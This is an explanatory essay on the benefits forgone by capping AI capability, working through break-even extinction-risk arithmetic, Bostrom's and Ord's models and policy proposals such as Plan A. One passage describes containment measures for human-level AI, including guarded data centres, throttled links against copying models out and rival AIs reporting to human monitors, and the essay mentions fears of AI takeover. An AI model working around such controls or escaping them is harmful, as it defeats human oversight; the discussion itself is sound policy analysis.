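# The benefits forgone by capping AI capability

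## What a cap on AI capability would delay, and how the cost is counted

A cap on AI capability is a binding limit that would stop developers from taking AI much beyond human-level general ability, either for a set time or until they meet some condition. The condition is usually alignment, a reliable way of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Superintelligence is general AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Supporters of a cap fear that it could escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

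The same AI might also cure diseases and make poor people much richer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He adds that his own father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A cap could put more families in that position. This loss is an opportunity cost because people would receive a benefit late or never, rather than lose something they already have.

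### Where the proposals would stop

The most detailed plan of this kind is "Plan A", the scenario in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the middle step in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate until the mid-2030s, then hold it at about the level of top human geniuses and run millions to billions of AI copies, many of them on alignment research.

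The ceiling sits near human level, at roughly the strongest system that people could both contain and put to work. Systems near that level resemble today's closely enough that today's alignment methods, which mostly work, might mostly work on them too. If the methods fail, people can still rely on containment. The AIs run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from rival companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Alexander does not expect any of these measures to contain a superintelligence.

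Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping much sooner in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would halt development, potentially for decades, before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research. It would leave existing models in use. Scher and colleagues say explicitly that the treaty would forgo beneficial capabilities.

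Amodei wants to slow AI development but not halt it. He has called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", a claim that Lifland (2026) quotes and disputes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. One of Amodei's proposals would have companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. This would delay the same benefits as a cap, but for a much shorter time.

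### The loss is a difference

The benefit forgone under a cap is what uncapped AI would have brought minus what capped AI and ordinary progress would bring anyway. Researchers would still use existing models, and in the Plan A version they would also have enormous numbers of human-level AIs. Ordinary medicine and economic growth would continue too. Suppose that in some future year uncapped AI would prevent 60 of every 100 deaths, and capped AI together with ordinary research would prevent 35. The forgone benefit would be the prevention of the other 25.

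The size of the remainder depends heavily on which cap is adopted. Supporters of Plan A expect the capped world to do very well. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describe an economy that would still roughly double every year. In the AI Futures Project's economic model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s even with the limits. Alexander says people who were hoping for cancer cures by 2050 would get them by 2035. If that is right, the cap forgoes fairly little medicine. But these forecasts come from people who want the cap, and the loss looks this small only if human-level AI can do nearly all of what they describe.

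In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that AI just short of general human ability would probably not cut death rates quickly, since new treatments must pass through long clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. This is a fair reason to expect smaller medical benefits under a cap. But trials would also delay a superhuman AI's drugs, so the expected benefits without a cap shrink too. The delays widen the gap between the two only if superhuman AI could get around trials in some way that a billion human-level researchers could not.

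Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, a capped world would have existing models and ordinary research, but not the billion extra researchers. The difference between the capped and uncapped worlds would then be larger and last longer.

### Four quantities

Whether a cap is worth having depends on how much benefit is forgone each year, how long the delay lasts, how much existential risk the delay removes, and how likely the cap is to be permanent. People who disagree about caps nearly always disagree about at least one of these, or about how to weigh them.

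Proposed delays range from months to decades. Lifland estimates that Amodei's waiting period would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Plan A delays superintelligence by ten years, and Scher and colleagues are prepared for a delay several times as long.

The risk removed is harder to estimate, because extra time makes AI safer only if people use it well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that companies can change the odds of harm by how carefully they train and inspect their models, and by whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Lifland agrees that the odds can change but thinks that getting them very low takes many years. He concludes that a slowdown in one country would not be enough, because the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

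One way a pause could backfire, according to Bostrom, is that a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban". Some people would welcome a permanent ban. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes one use of a global pause as taking steps to "fortify" it so that it can last indefinitely. Alexander himself worries that the Plan A deal would collapse before the alignment work was done, so he wants to finish within a decade or two.

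### A baseline calculation

Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, out of some 8.2 billion people alive. Delay looks worst if we assume that superhuman AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, that capped AI would prevent none, and that all lives count equally. A year's delay would then mean 62 million deaths, compared with 8.2 billion from extinction.

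62 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.75%

So a year of delay loses as many lives, on average, as adding about 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk. This figure is the break-even risk reduction, the fall in the probability of catastrophe at which the delay saves as many lives as it loses. A one-year cap would save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by a full point, but not if it lowered it by only half a point.

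If uncapped AI prevented only a quarter of deaths beyond those that capped AI and ordinary research would prevent anyway, the yearly loss would fall to about 15.5 million lives and the break-even to about 0.19 points. The table applies both assumptions to delays of different lengths, holding population and the death rate constant.

| Delay | Deaths in that time | Break-even if all are preventable | Break-even if a quarter are |
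|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 5 months (waiting period, Lifland's estimate) | 18–26 million | 0.2–0.3 points | 0.06–0.08 points |
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.75 points | 0.19 points |
| 10 years (Plan A) | 620 million | 7.5 points | 1.9 points |
| 20 years | 1.24 billion | 15 points | 3.8 points |

Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. A ten-year cap that removed that whole risk would pass whether all deaths are preventable or only a quarter are. A cap that removed half the risk would pass comfortably if a quarter are preventable, but fail if all are. The preventable share matters as much here as the risk does, but it is debated far less.

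This count depends heavily on the chance that the cap becomes permanent. If it does, everyone now alive will eventually die of ordinary causes. Under the first assumption, superhuman AI would have prevented all those deaths, so a permanent cap would lose 8.2 billion lives, as many as extinction would. Each percentage point added to the chance of a permanent cap therefore cancels most of a one-point reduction in extinction risk.

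That equivalence is suspect because a count of deaths treats dying at 85 after an ordinary life as the same loss as dying at eight along with everyone else. Most people who die in a given year are old and had few years left, whereas the average person alive has about 40, by Bostrom's rounding. The calculation therefore overstates the loss from delay if lifespans stay as they are. But if superhuman AI could reverse ageing, the 85-year-old would lose as many future years as the child, and counting their lives equally would be about right. Bostrom's models of when to launch superintelligence rely on that possibility.

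Cures would not arrive as soon as superhuman AI did, but a cap would still delay them. If cures trail superhuman AI by eight years with or without a cap, a one-year cap delays them by one year, and a year's worth of deaths that they would have prevented still occur, only later. The lag reduces the harm from the cap only if people use the time under the cap to shorten the lag, or if ordinary medicine catches up in the meantime.

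Other omissions make the harm of delay look smaller than it is. The roughly 8.1 billion people who survive a year of delay also spend that year without the improvements AI would have made to their lives, which could be a great loss for someone poor or in chronic pain. Alexander also mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which aligned AI might help prevent and whose cumulative risk grows the longer the world goes without it.

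### Who counts

The largest omission is people who do not exist yet, and how to count them is a question for moral philosophy rather than forecasting. On the person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist, or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. Extinction is then the death of 8.2 billion people, which can be weighed against other deaths, as in the calculation above. On the impersonal view, creating good future lives is also a benefit, so the loss from extinction includes all the lives that would have followed.

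Counting future people greatly lowers the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay. Suppose, very modestly, that ten times as many people would live in the future as live now. Extinction would then mean about 90 billion lives lost, while a year's delay would still mean 62 million, so the break-even reduction falls from 0.75 percentage points to about 0.07. With a long enough future it falls almost to zero, and nearly any reduction in risk justifies a year's delay, provided the cap eventually ends.

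Bostrom's paper takes the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work, so its conclusions hold only for readers who accept that starting point or want to see where it leads. The person-affecting view does not by itself require a fast launch. A healthy 20-year-old who cares only about people now alive has time to wait some years for a safer launch, though a 90-year-old mostly does not.

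### When a cap would start to cost anything

A cap delays no benefits until developers could otherwise exceed it, and in late 2026 some forecasters think that point is close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029.

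The forecasters, most of whom also wrote Plan A, were influenced most by an estimate from the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is now improving its AI about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. METR's range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. The forecasters have not worked out why their earlier model missed the change.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano shares their alarm. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause, though the same round-up has a section on the many sceptics. If the sceptics are right, a cap at human level would restrict nothing for years and delay almost no benefits in that time. Alexander similarly concedes that Plan A matters little if AI is only on track for a few nice inventions in the 2040s. The treaty from Scher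 and colleagues, however, would bind at once, because its limit on the scale of training is slightly below what many near-frontier models had already used by 2025.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would ban superintelligent AI. It has not become law.

A plan with a fixed end date also causes a longer delay if superintelligence would otherwise arrive sooner. Plan A runs for ten years, from 2030 to 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028, waiting until 2040 would delay it by twelve years, and the break-even under the harshest assumptions would rise from 7.5 points to about nine.

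## The case for safety over speed because the future is so large

Counting future people lowers the break-even by an amount that depends on how many of them there could be. Bostrom (2003) took up that question in *Astronomical Waste*, long before he wrote about when to launch superintelligence. He asks how much humanity loses by settling space later than it could. The paper is about advanced technology in general and hardly mentions AI. It bears on a cap because superhuman AI would presumably bring that technology sooner, so capping AI would delay whatever depends on it.

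### From stars to lives

Bostrom starts with the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and takes it to contain about 10¹³ stars, or ten trillion. He then borrows an estimate that a planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain, on a typical estimate, performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. The rest is multiplication and division:

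10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations a second = 10⁵⁵ operations a second

10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per mind = 10³⁸ minds running at once

If each simulated mind lives for about a century, every century of delay means roughly 10³⁸ fewer lives, which Bostrom puts at about 10²⁹ lives a second.

The estimate that includes simulated people assumes that a computer simulation of a brain has experiences, as the brain does. For readers who doubt this, Bostrom gives a second figure that counts only biological humans. If ten billion of them could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean more than 10¹³ lives forgone.

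Bostrom means both figures to be low. An earlier estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives a century was based on how fast the universe's usable energy runs down, and it assumed that a civilisation could use all of that energy. Bostrom considers this assumption far too generous for a lower bound. He also ignores everything beyond the supercluster, partly because someone else might get there first.

Taken alone, these estimates are an extraordinarily strong reason to hurry. If we count only biological humans, settling space one second sooner would add more than ten trillion lives. A delay of a few millionths of a second would lose about as many lives as the 62 million deaths each year.

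### Why the numbers then favour safety

Reaching the stars sooner has value only if humanity survives to get there. A standard utilitarian wants to maximize expected total wellbeing, which depends on how likely humanity is to reach the stars as well as how soon. A delay reduces that total slightly, whereas extinction removes nearly all of it.

Suppose a spacefaring civilisation would last a billion years and produce value at a steady rate. Starting a year late then loses one billionth of the total. One percentage point of extinction risk loses one hundredth of it, which is as much as the value of ten million years:

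1% × 1 billion years = 10 million years

Bostrom notes that galaxies last for billions of years and concludes, without showing his calculation, that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Any delay that people could realistically cause would be far shorter, so for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk is "priority number one, two, three and four".

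The result of this calculation doesn't depend on how many lives a star can support. Whether that number is ten billion or vastly more, it multiplies both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction, so the ratio between them stays the same. Objecting that 10³⁸ is implausibly large therefore does little to weaken the argument. Evidence that the future will be short would weaken it more.

The future would have to be very short for speed to matter more than safety. The shortest timeline that *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives has humanity lasting only as long as a typical mammalian species, which leaves a bit over 200,000 years. Even if nobody ever left Earth and each of those years was equally good, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of 2,000 years.

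### How much slips out of reach each year

The loss can also be measured more physically, without assuming a steady billion years. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies keep passing beyond the range of any ship or signal that could leave Earth. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within range and that about three drop out each year. The reachable volume shrinks by one part in 5 billion a year, or 1% in 50 million years. A delay of a billion years would put about a fifth of these galaxies out of reach. The proportions are much the same for ships travelling at 2% of the speed of light as for light itself.

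Paul Christiano reached a similar answer in 2013 with a simpler argument, which the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* (2023) summarises. The cosmos has existed for around 10 billion years, so it would be odd if the processes that wear it down had suddenly started destroying much more than one part in 10 billion of its potential each year, and astronomers see no sign of that. On this estimate, a decade of delay loses about a billionth of everything attainable. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade is an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much.

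The table compares these estimates with the earlier one for people alive today. The last column gives the reduction in extinction risk that would justify a ten-year cap such as Plan A.

| Basis for the yearly loss | Share lost per year | Delay worth one point of risk | Break-even for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steady billion years of value | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years | 0.000001 points |
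| Galaxies passing out of reach | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years | 0.0000002 points |
| Age of the cosmos | 1 in 10 billion | 100 million years | 0.0000001 points |
| 200,000 more years on Earth | 1 in 200,000 | 2,000 years | 0.005 points |
| Living people only, all deaths preventable | 1 in 130 | 16 months | 7.5 points |

The first three rows differ by a factor of ten, but this hardly matters because all three are so far from the last. Ord's figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and he says a very different model would need a new analysis.

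Ord also gives a reason to think Bostrom's picture of suns shining on empty rooms overstates the waste. Less than 0.1% of the mass of stars will ever leave them as starlight. Dropping matter into a black hole could release nearly 6% of its mass as light, so a civilisation that could do this would still have almost all of its fuel if it arrived late. It might even choose to wait, because computing takes less energy in colder surroundings and the universe cools as it expands. Ord treats this as an upper bound, since hardware may not work at such temperatures. But if it is even partly right, starting early matters mainly for the galaxies that would otherwise move out of reach.

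### Discounting, and the dangers that continue under a cap

Economists usually give less weight to benefits the later they come, and even a modest discount rate greatly reduces how much delay a given cut in extinction risk can justify. At 1% a year, each year of delay takes about 1% off the discounted value of the whole future, so cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify only about one year of delay. A ten-year cap would have to cut extinction risk by nine or ten points, which is a harder test than the one for living people. Bostrom says his conclusion about the size of the waste can hold with some discounting, but the ten-million-year figure requires almost no discounting.

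Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* considers the usual reasons for discounting future benefits. Later money is worth less because it cannot be invested in the meantime and because later people will probably be richer, but the quantity at stake here is wellbeing, and a person's wellbeing does not count for less because they are richer. People may also be impatient and prefer one treat now to two later, but experiments find that they are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefit goes to somebody else. Like most moral philosophers, Ord rejects discounting wellbeing based on time alone, and it is hard to see why a death in 2400 should matter less than one in 2040.

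The remaining reason to discount later benefits is much harder to dismiss, because humanity may not survive to enjoy them. Ord prefers to model that risk directly instead of including it in a discount rate. Doing so for a cap on AI capability reveals a loss that is missed when we count only galaxies.

Suppose that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers unrelated to AI carry a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe per decade, and that aligned superhuman AI would end them. A ten-year cap would prolong the exposure by a decade, adding 0.1 percentage points of risk. That loss is small, but it is a hundred thousand times the one in the table's first row. If the risk is 1% per decade, the cap would add a full percentage point.

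The result is the same if AI would do nothing about these dangers, though for a different reason. With a 0.1% risk every decade for ever, humanity would last about 10,000 more years on average. Ten years is a thousandth of that, which again comes to 0.1 points. The long futures in the table therefore depend on risk eventually falling to almost nothing. Ord thinks spreading out into many independent settlements would help, because civilisation could survive the loss of some of them.

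So supporters of a cap cannot say that delay loses almost nothing on the impersonal view. Delay would put only a negligible share of the reachable galaxies out of reach, but it would also postpone any help AI could give against other dangers. How much that matters depends on how large those dangers are and how much AI would reduce them, and nobody knows either figure well.

### If lives do not simply add up

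Bostrom also assumes that value is aggregative, meaning that one person's happiness does not count for less because many other people are happy too. Many people doubt this. They might think that the trillionth happy life adds less to the world than the first, perhaps because variety matters and later lives repeat earlier ones. Bostrom answers that his conclusion holds as long as some significant part of value is aggregative.

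A stronger answer, at least on the question of speed, is that diminishing value makes cosmic delay matter even less compared with extinction. If each extra life matters less than the one before, the lives lost to a year's delay matter least, because they would have been added to an immense total. Extinction would also take the earlier, more valuable ones.

If the value of a population levels off as it grows very large, the claim that future people vastly outweigh present ones is weaker, and the 62 million deaths a year again matter in judging a cap. How much they matter depends on how quickly the value levels off, and there is no agreed figure for that.

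Other objections concern the argument's assumptions and the limits of its method. Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak, or undemanding, assumption because people commonly think that most present lives are. But if an advanced civilisation produced more misery than happiness, neither reaching it sooner nor surviving to reach it would be good. He also counts the end of humanity as the end of nearly all value, while some critics of delay think AI would replace humanity and carry civilisation on. Ord says that his own framework, which calculates value, does not account for personal freedoms or unbreakable rules. Someone who believes that a government may not withhold a cure from the living for the sake of people who may never exist would still object, however much delay the calculation justified.

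### Lasting changes other than extinction

Ord models history as a curve. Its height is how much value humanity is producing at a given moment, and the area under it is the total. A delay shifts the rest of the curve to the right, and whether that reduces the total depends on what brings human history to an end.

If something outside human control, such as the sun burning out, fixes when humanity ends, a year's delay adds a year at today's level of progress and removes one at the end, so the loss is the difference in value between those two years. But if humanity's own technology causes the end, the delay may postpone that too. In that case, humanity gains an extra year at today's level and loses none at the end. Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that because we know so little about which of these is right, the case for speeding up progress in general is much weaker than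 it looks.

A cap differs from a general delay because it is meant to let alignment research get ahead of capability. Ord thinks changing the order of advances in this way is a better target than changing their overall speed.

The same framework can show how survival compares with other lasting changes. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125, which does exactly as much good as making every future moment 1.25% better. This fits an adjustment to Bostrom's argument that the philosopher Nick Beckstead proposed in 2013. Beckstead argued that the size of the future shows that lasting effects matter most, and that extinction is only one of them. Values, institutions and social norms might also become fixed in ways that later generations cannot easily change.

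The worst of these cases already count as existential catastrophes, but the milder ones, which do not, could still decide whether a cap is worthwhile. Suppose a cap raises the chance of survival from 90% to 95%, but the system that enforces it leaves power in so few hands that the whole future is 6% less good. The expected value falls from 90% to about 89% of the value of a certain, undamaged future, so the cap does slightly more harm than good. A rushed launch could also concentrate power, and might do so more thoroughly. Counting extinction risk alone can therefore give the wrong answer, though Beckstead's adjustment does not favour either side.

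Ord cautions that, for most claims of this sort, many improvements would happen eventually anyway and many mistakes would eventually be repaired. A change affects the whole future only if nobody would otherwise have made it later and nobody later undoes it. Extinction meets this condition automatically, but a bad treaty would have to be very durable to do so.

### A cap that never ends

On the impersonal view, a permanent cap on AI capability could be an existential catastrophe even if everybody survives. If reaching the stars, or doing most of what is worth doing there, requires superhuman AI, then giving it up forever would lose nearly as much as extinction would.

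The chance that a cap becomes permanent must therefore be subtracted from the safety gain. Suppose a cap cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 5% but brings a 1% chance of permanent relinquishment. The probability of a full future then rises from 90% to 94%, a gain of four percentage points instead of five. If the chance of permanence were 5%, the cap would gain nothing. Ten years of delay would lose cosmic time worth only about a millionth of a percentage point, so even a slim chance of permanence matters far more than the length of the cap.

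How bad a permanent cap would be is debatable. People would still be alive, and might have good lives on Earth for a very long time. If their future were worth a tenth of the full one, a 1% chance of permanence would subtract 0.9 points from the gain. Their future might also be worth much more than that. Supporting ten billion biological humans per star, as Bostrom estimates, does not obviously require superhuman AI, and a civilisation with billions of human-level AIs would have a long time to work out space travel. On Ord's figures, it could take ten million years to do so and lose only 0.2% of the galaxies. In that case, a permanent cap would not be an existential catastrophe, and the gain in the example would be close to the full five points.

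For people now alive, a cap that lasted 1,000 years would be effectively permanent, denying them everything superhuman AI might have done. On the impersonal view, the lost cosmic time would amount to only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. But the other dangers would go on accumulating, and at 0.1% a decade they would add up to nearly a 10% chance of catastrophe over the thousand years. A very long cap can therefore be disastrous on the impersonal view without being permanent. The past record of temporary bans bears on how likely such an outcome is.

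### Utilitarians who count only existing people

In the last part of his 2003 paper, Bostrom considers what follows for a utilitarian who takes the person-affecting view. In principle this view also counts future people who will exist whatever anyone does, but Bostrom points out that there are almost none. Any decision large enough to shape the future also changes who meets whom and which sperm fertilises which egg, and so who is born. Hardly any future person can therefore be made better or worse off by such a decision.

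On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because of what it does to people already alive. Bostrom first supposes that none of them could expect to live long enough to benefit from settling space. Sudden extinction would then cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives, the world population he used. That would be a terrible loss, but he places it in the same range as the losses from poverty, hunger and disease. A utilitarian who held this view would have no simple rule to follow, and might do more good working on malaria than working to prevent extinction, depending on the opportunities available.

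He then drops the supposition. Some people alive in 2003 might live to see ageing halted and reversed, through a burst of technological progress or through medicine working at the scale of molecules. He argues that technological forecasts have such a poor record that nobody should be confident enough to put the chance below 1%.

Even a 1% chance could matter a great deal, because the benefit might be so large. Suppose it is a billion more subjective years of good life. A 1% chance of that is worth ten million years on average, or 250,000 times the 40 years that extinction would otherwise take. Bostrom acknowledges the objection that extra wealth soon stops making people much happier, and that Bill Gates does not seem to have an enormously better life than people with far less money. But future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and Bostrom sees no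 clear reason why the value of those must diminish in the same way.

Such a prize gives living people a much stronger reason to avoid extinction, but also a reason to hurry that the impersonal utilitarian lacks, since they gain nothing if humanity reaches the stars after they have died. If everyone who survived until the technology arrived would share the prize equally, a year's delay would break even for them if it reduced the risk of extinction by 0.75 points, the same as in the baseline. That is several million times the reduction the impersonal utilitarian would require. Someone concerned only with living people and an impersonal utilitarian could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about almost any proposed cap.

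In 2003, Bostrom said only that a person-affecting utilitarian must weigh the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of their dying in a catastrophe, which left the matter unsettled. He attempts that calculation in his 2026 models.

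## The case for moving fast because people alive today are dying

In February 2026, Bostrom returned to the calculation he had left unsettled in 2003. In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks when to launch superintelligence if we consider only the people alive today.

Earlier work had already suggested that living people have reason to hurry. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that a superintelligence would probably develop ways to end ageing and disease. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on his 2014 book, records that the person-affecting view favours speed because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die this century. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that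 selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have bypass surgery. The operation might kill the patient, but success would bring many healthy years. The patient can wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom prefers this analogy to Russian roulette, which critics often use, because a person can stay safe by declining to play. He argues that humanity has no such option, since age and disease will kill everyone now alive if superintelligence isn't built.

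The patient in Bostrom's analogy has only months to live, whereas the average person alive today has about 40 years. Someone with 40 years left could spend quite a few of them looking for a better surgeon. How long the search should last depends on how fast surgeons are improving, and most of the paper is about the equivalent question for AI.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 more years on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everybody's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07%. At that rate people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

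(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

The threshold falls a long way if superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing itself turns out to be very hard to treat:

(1 − x) × 60 > 40, so x < 33%

The threshold rises again if life after the launch is better than life now. If each year is twice as good, the 33% becomes 67%, and if each year is ten times as good, it becomes 93%.

In the discussion under the version he posted on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom says it would be highly misleading to call the 97% risk acceptable. The figure is only the level of risk at which average life expectancy stops rising. It doesn't account for, among other things, who gets the extra years or whether people value their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth.

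The comparison with "never" is also of limited use for judging a cap, because most supporters of a cap want to lift it eventually.

### How long to wait

To find the best launch date, Bostrom assumes that safety research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk every year. The launch date that gives living people the most expected years is then:

t* = (1/r) × ln( p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) )

- t* is the best time to launch, in years from now.
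- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- g is the fraction of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year.
- r is the same speed of progress written as a continuous rate, r = −ln(1 − g).
- m₀ is the yearly risk of death before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly risk of death after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%.

Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Then r is about 0.105, and:

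t* = (1/0.105) × ln( 0.5 × 0.130 / 0.0243 ) ≈ 9.4 years

If safety improves by 50% a year, the best wait is about 3.9 years. If it improves by only 1% a year, the number inside the logarithm is 0.72. Waiting saves more years of life than it loses only when that number is above 1, so the best time to launch is now, at a 50% risk of killing everyone.

That last result is surprising, but it follows from what a year's wait gains and loses. At 1% progress, waiting a year lowers the risk from 50% to 49.5%, which saves 0.5% of humanity on average. During that year, 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes, and half of them would have survived a launch and lived for centuries. The wait therefore loses about 1.25% to gain 0.5%. At 10% progress, the first year's gain is five percentage points, so waiting is better at first. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and after 9.4 years it no longer outweighs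 the loss from ordinary deaths.

Rearranging the formula gives the level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile, (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r):

| Risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait, if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 12 months |

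Both slow and fast progress therefore favour an early launch. When progress is slow, people die waiting while the risk barely falls, and when it is fast, the risk soon becomes so low that waiting longer gains little. The best wait is longest when progress is about 7% or 8% a year, and even then it is under ten years from a starting risk of 50%. From a starting risk of 10%, no rate of progress justifies waiting much more than a year and a half. Plan A's ten-year wait is too long at either starting risk.

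Some waits are much longer. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, the formula gives 31.4 years. (The paper's own table has 14.3 years here, which a reader on LessWrong identified as a mistake.)

Another reader there worried that a planner who repeated the calculation every year for the people then alive would postpone the launch forever. That doesn't happen in this model. A year into the 9.4-year wait, the risk has fallen to 45%, and the same formula gives a remaining wait of 8.4 years.

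### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications, one on top of another. The table shows the best wait when the risk starts at 50%.

| Model | 1% progress a year | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Adding life twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
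| Adding risk aversion | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting future years favors a longer wait for superintelligence because most of its benefits lie centuries away. At 3% a year, a 1,400-year life is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and a 40-year life about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, rather than 35 times as much, which doesn't justify a 50% risk of death.

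The better life would be after superintelligence, the shorter the best wait before launching it, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, with 3% discounting and 10% progress a year in reducing the risk, it would still be best to wait until the risk fell to about 34%, because a short wait improves people's chances of ever reaching that life. Discounting otherwise favors a longer wait, but it favors a shorter one when the gap in quality is large enough, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

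Risk-averse people value extra years less the more years they already have, which makes them more cautious about gambling with their lives. A number called gamma measures how quickly that value falls. Bostrom uses 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. Someone with that gamma would refuse a coin toss between instant death and twice their remaining life, but would accept if winning gave them a little over two and a half times their remaining life. Many people would surely still refuse that second bet. Bostrom also tries values from 0.15 to 0.35 and a different formula for risk aversion, and the best waiting times stay broadly similar.

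The remaining risk is high even at the best launch date. With all three complications and 10% progress a year, the chance of killing everyone at that date is 20.6%. With 50% progress a year, it is 4.2%.

### A short pause once the system exists

Bostrom doubts that a year of safety work is equally productive whenever it happens, which the model has assumed so far. Until the system in question exists, researchers have to work on weaker predecessors and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly, test it in confinement and use it to help with the research. He expects a burst of progress at that point, then diminishing returns as researchers use up the easier ideas.

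In his version with phases, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system becomes available, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. These rates are guesses. At these rates, safety work removes nearly half the risk in the first 16 months or so.

Suppose the system is five years away, a launch today would carry a 50% risk, and that risk falls by 5% a year until then. The risk would be about 39% when the system arrived. The best pause would then be 1.3 years, which would lower the risk to roughly 20%. If the risk today were 20%, the best pause would be about nine months, and if it were 99%, nearly six years.

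The exact lengths shouldn't be given much weight. Many of the best pauses in the paper last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which is when Bostrom assumes progress slows down. If the burst lasted five years instead of 16 months, many of them would be much longer. The paper does support the conclusion that a pause is worth most when safety research is most productive.

Bostrom also considers the case where people can speed up the system's arrival. In the example with a 50% risk, the best choice is to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, launching it 3.7 years before the original arrival date. At a starting risk of 80%, speeding up its arrival is no longer worthwhile.

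With safety tests, developers follow a rule for responding to evidence instead of a fixed date. In this version, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work cuts the risk by another 20%, and a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would therefore pass four times out of five. Such tests can identify terrible systems but can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

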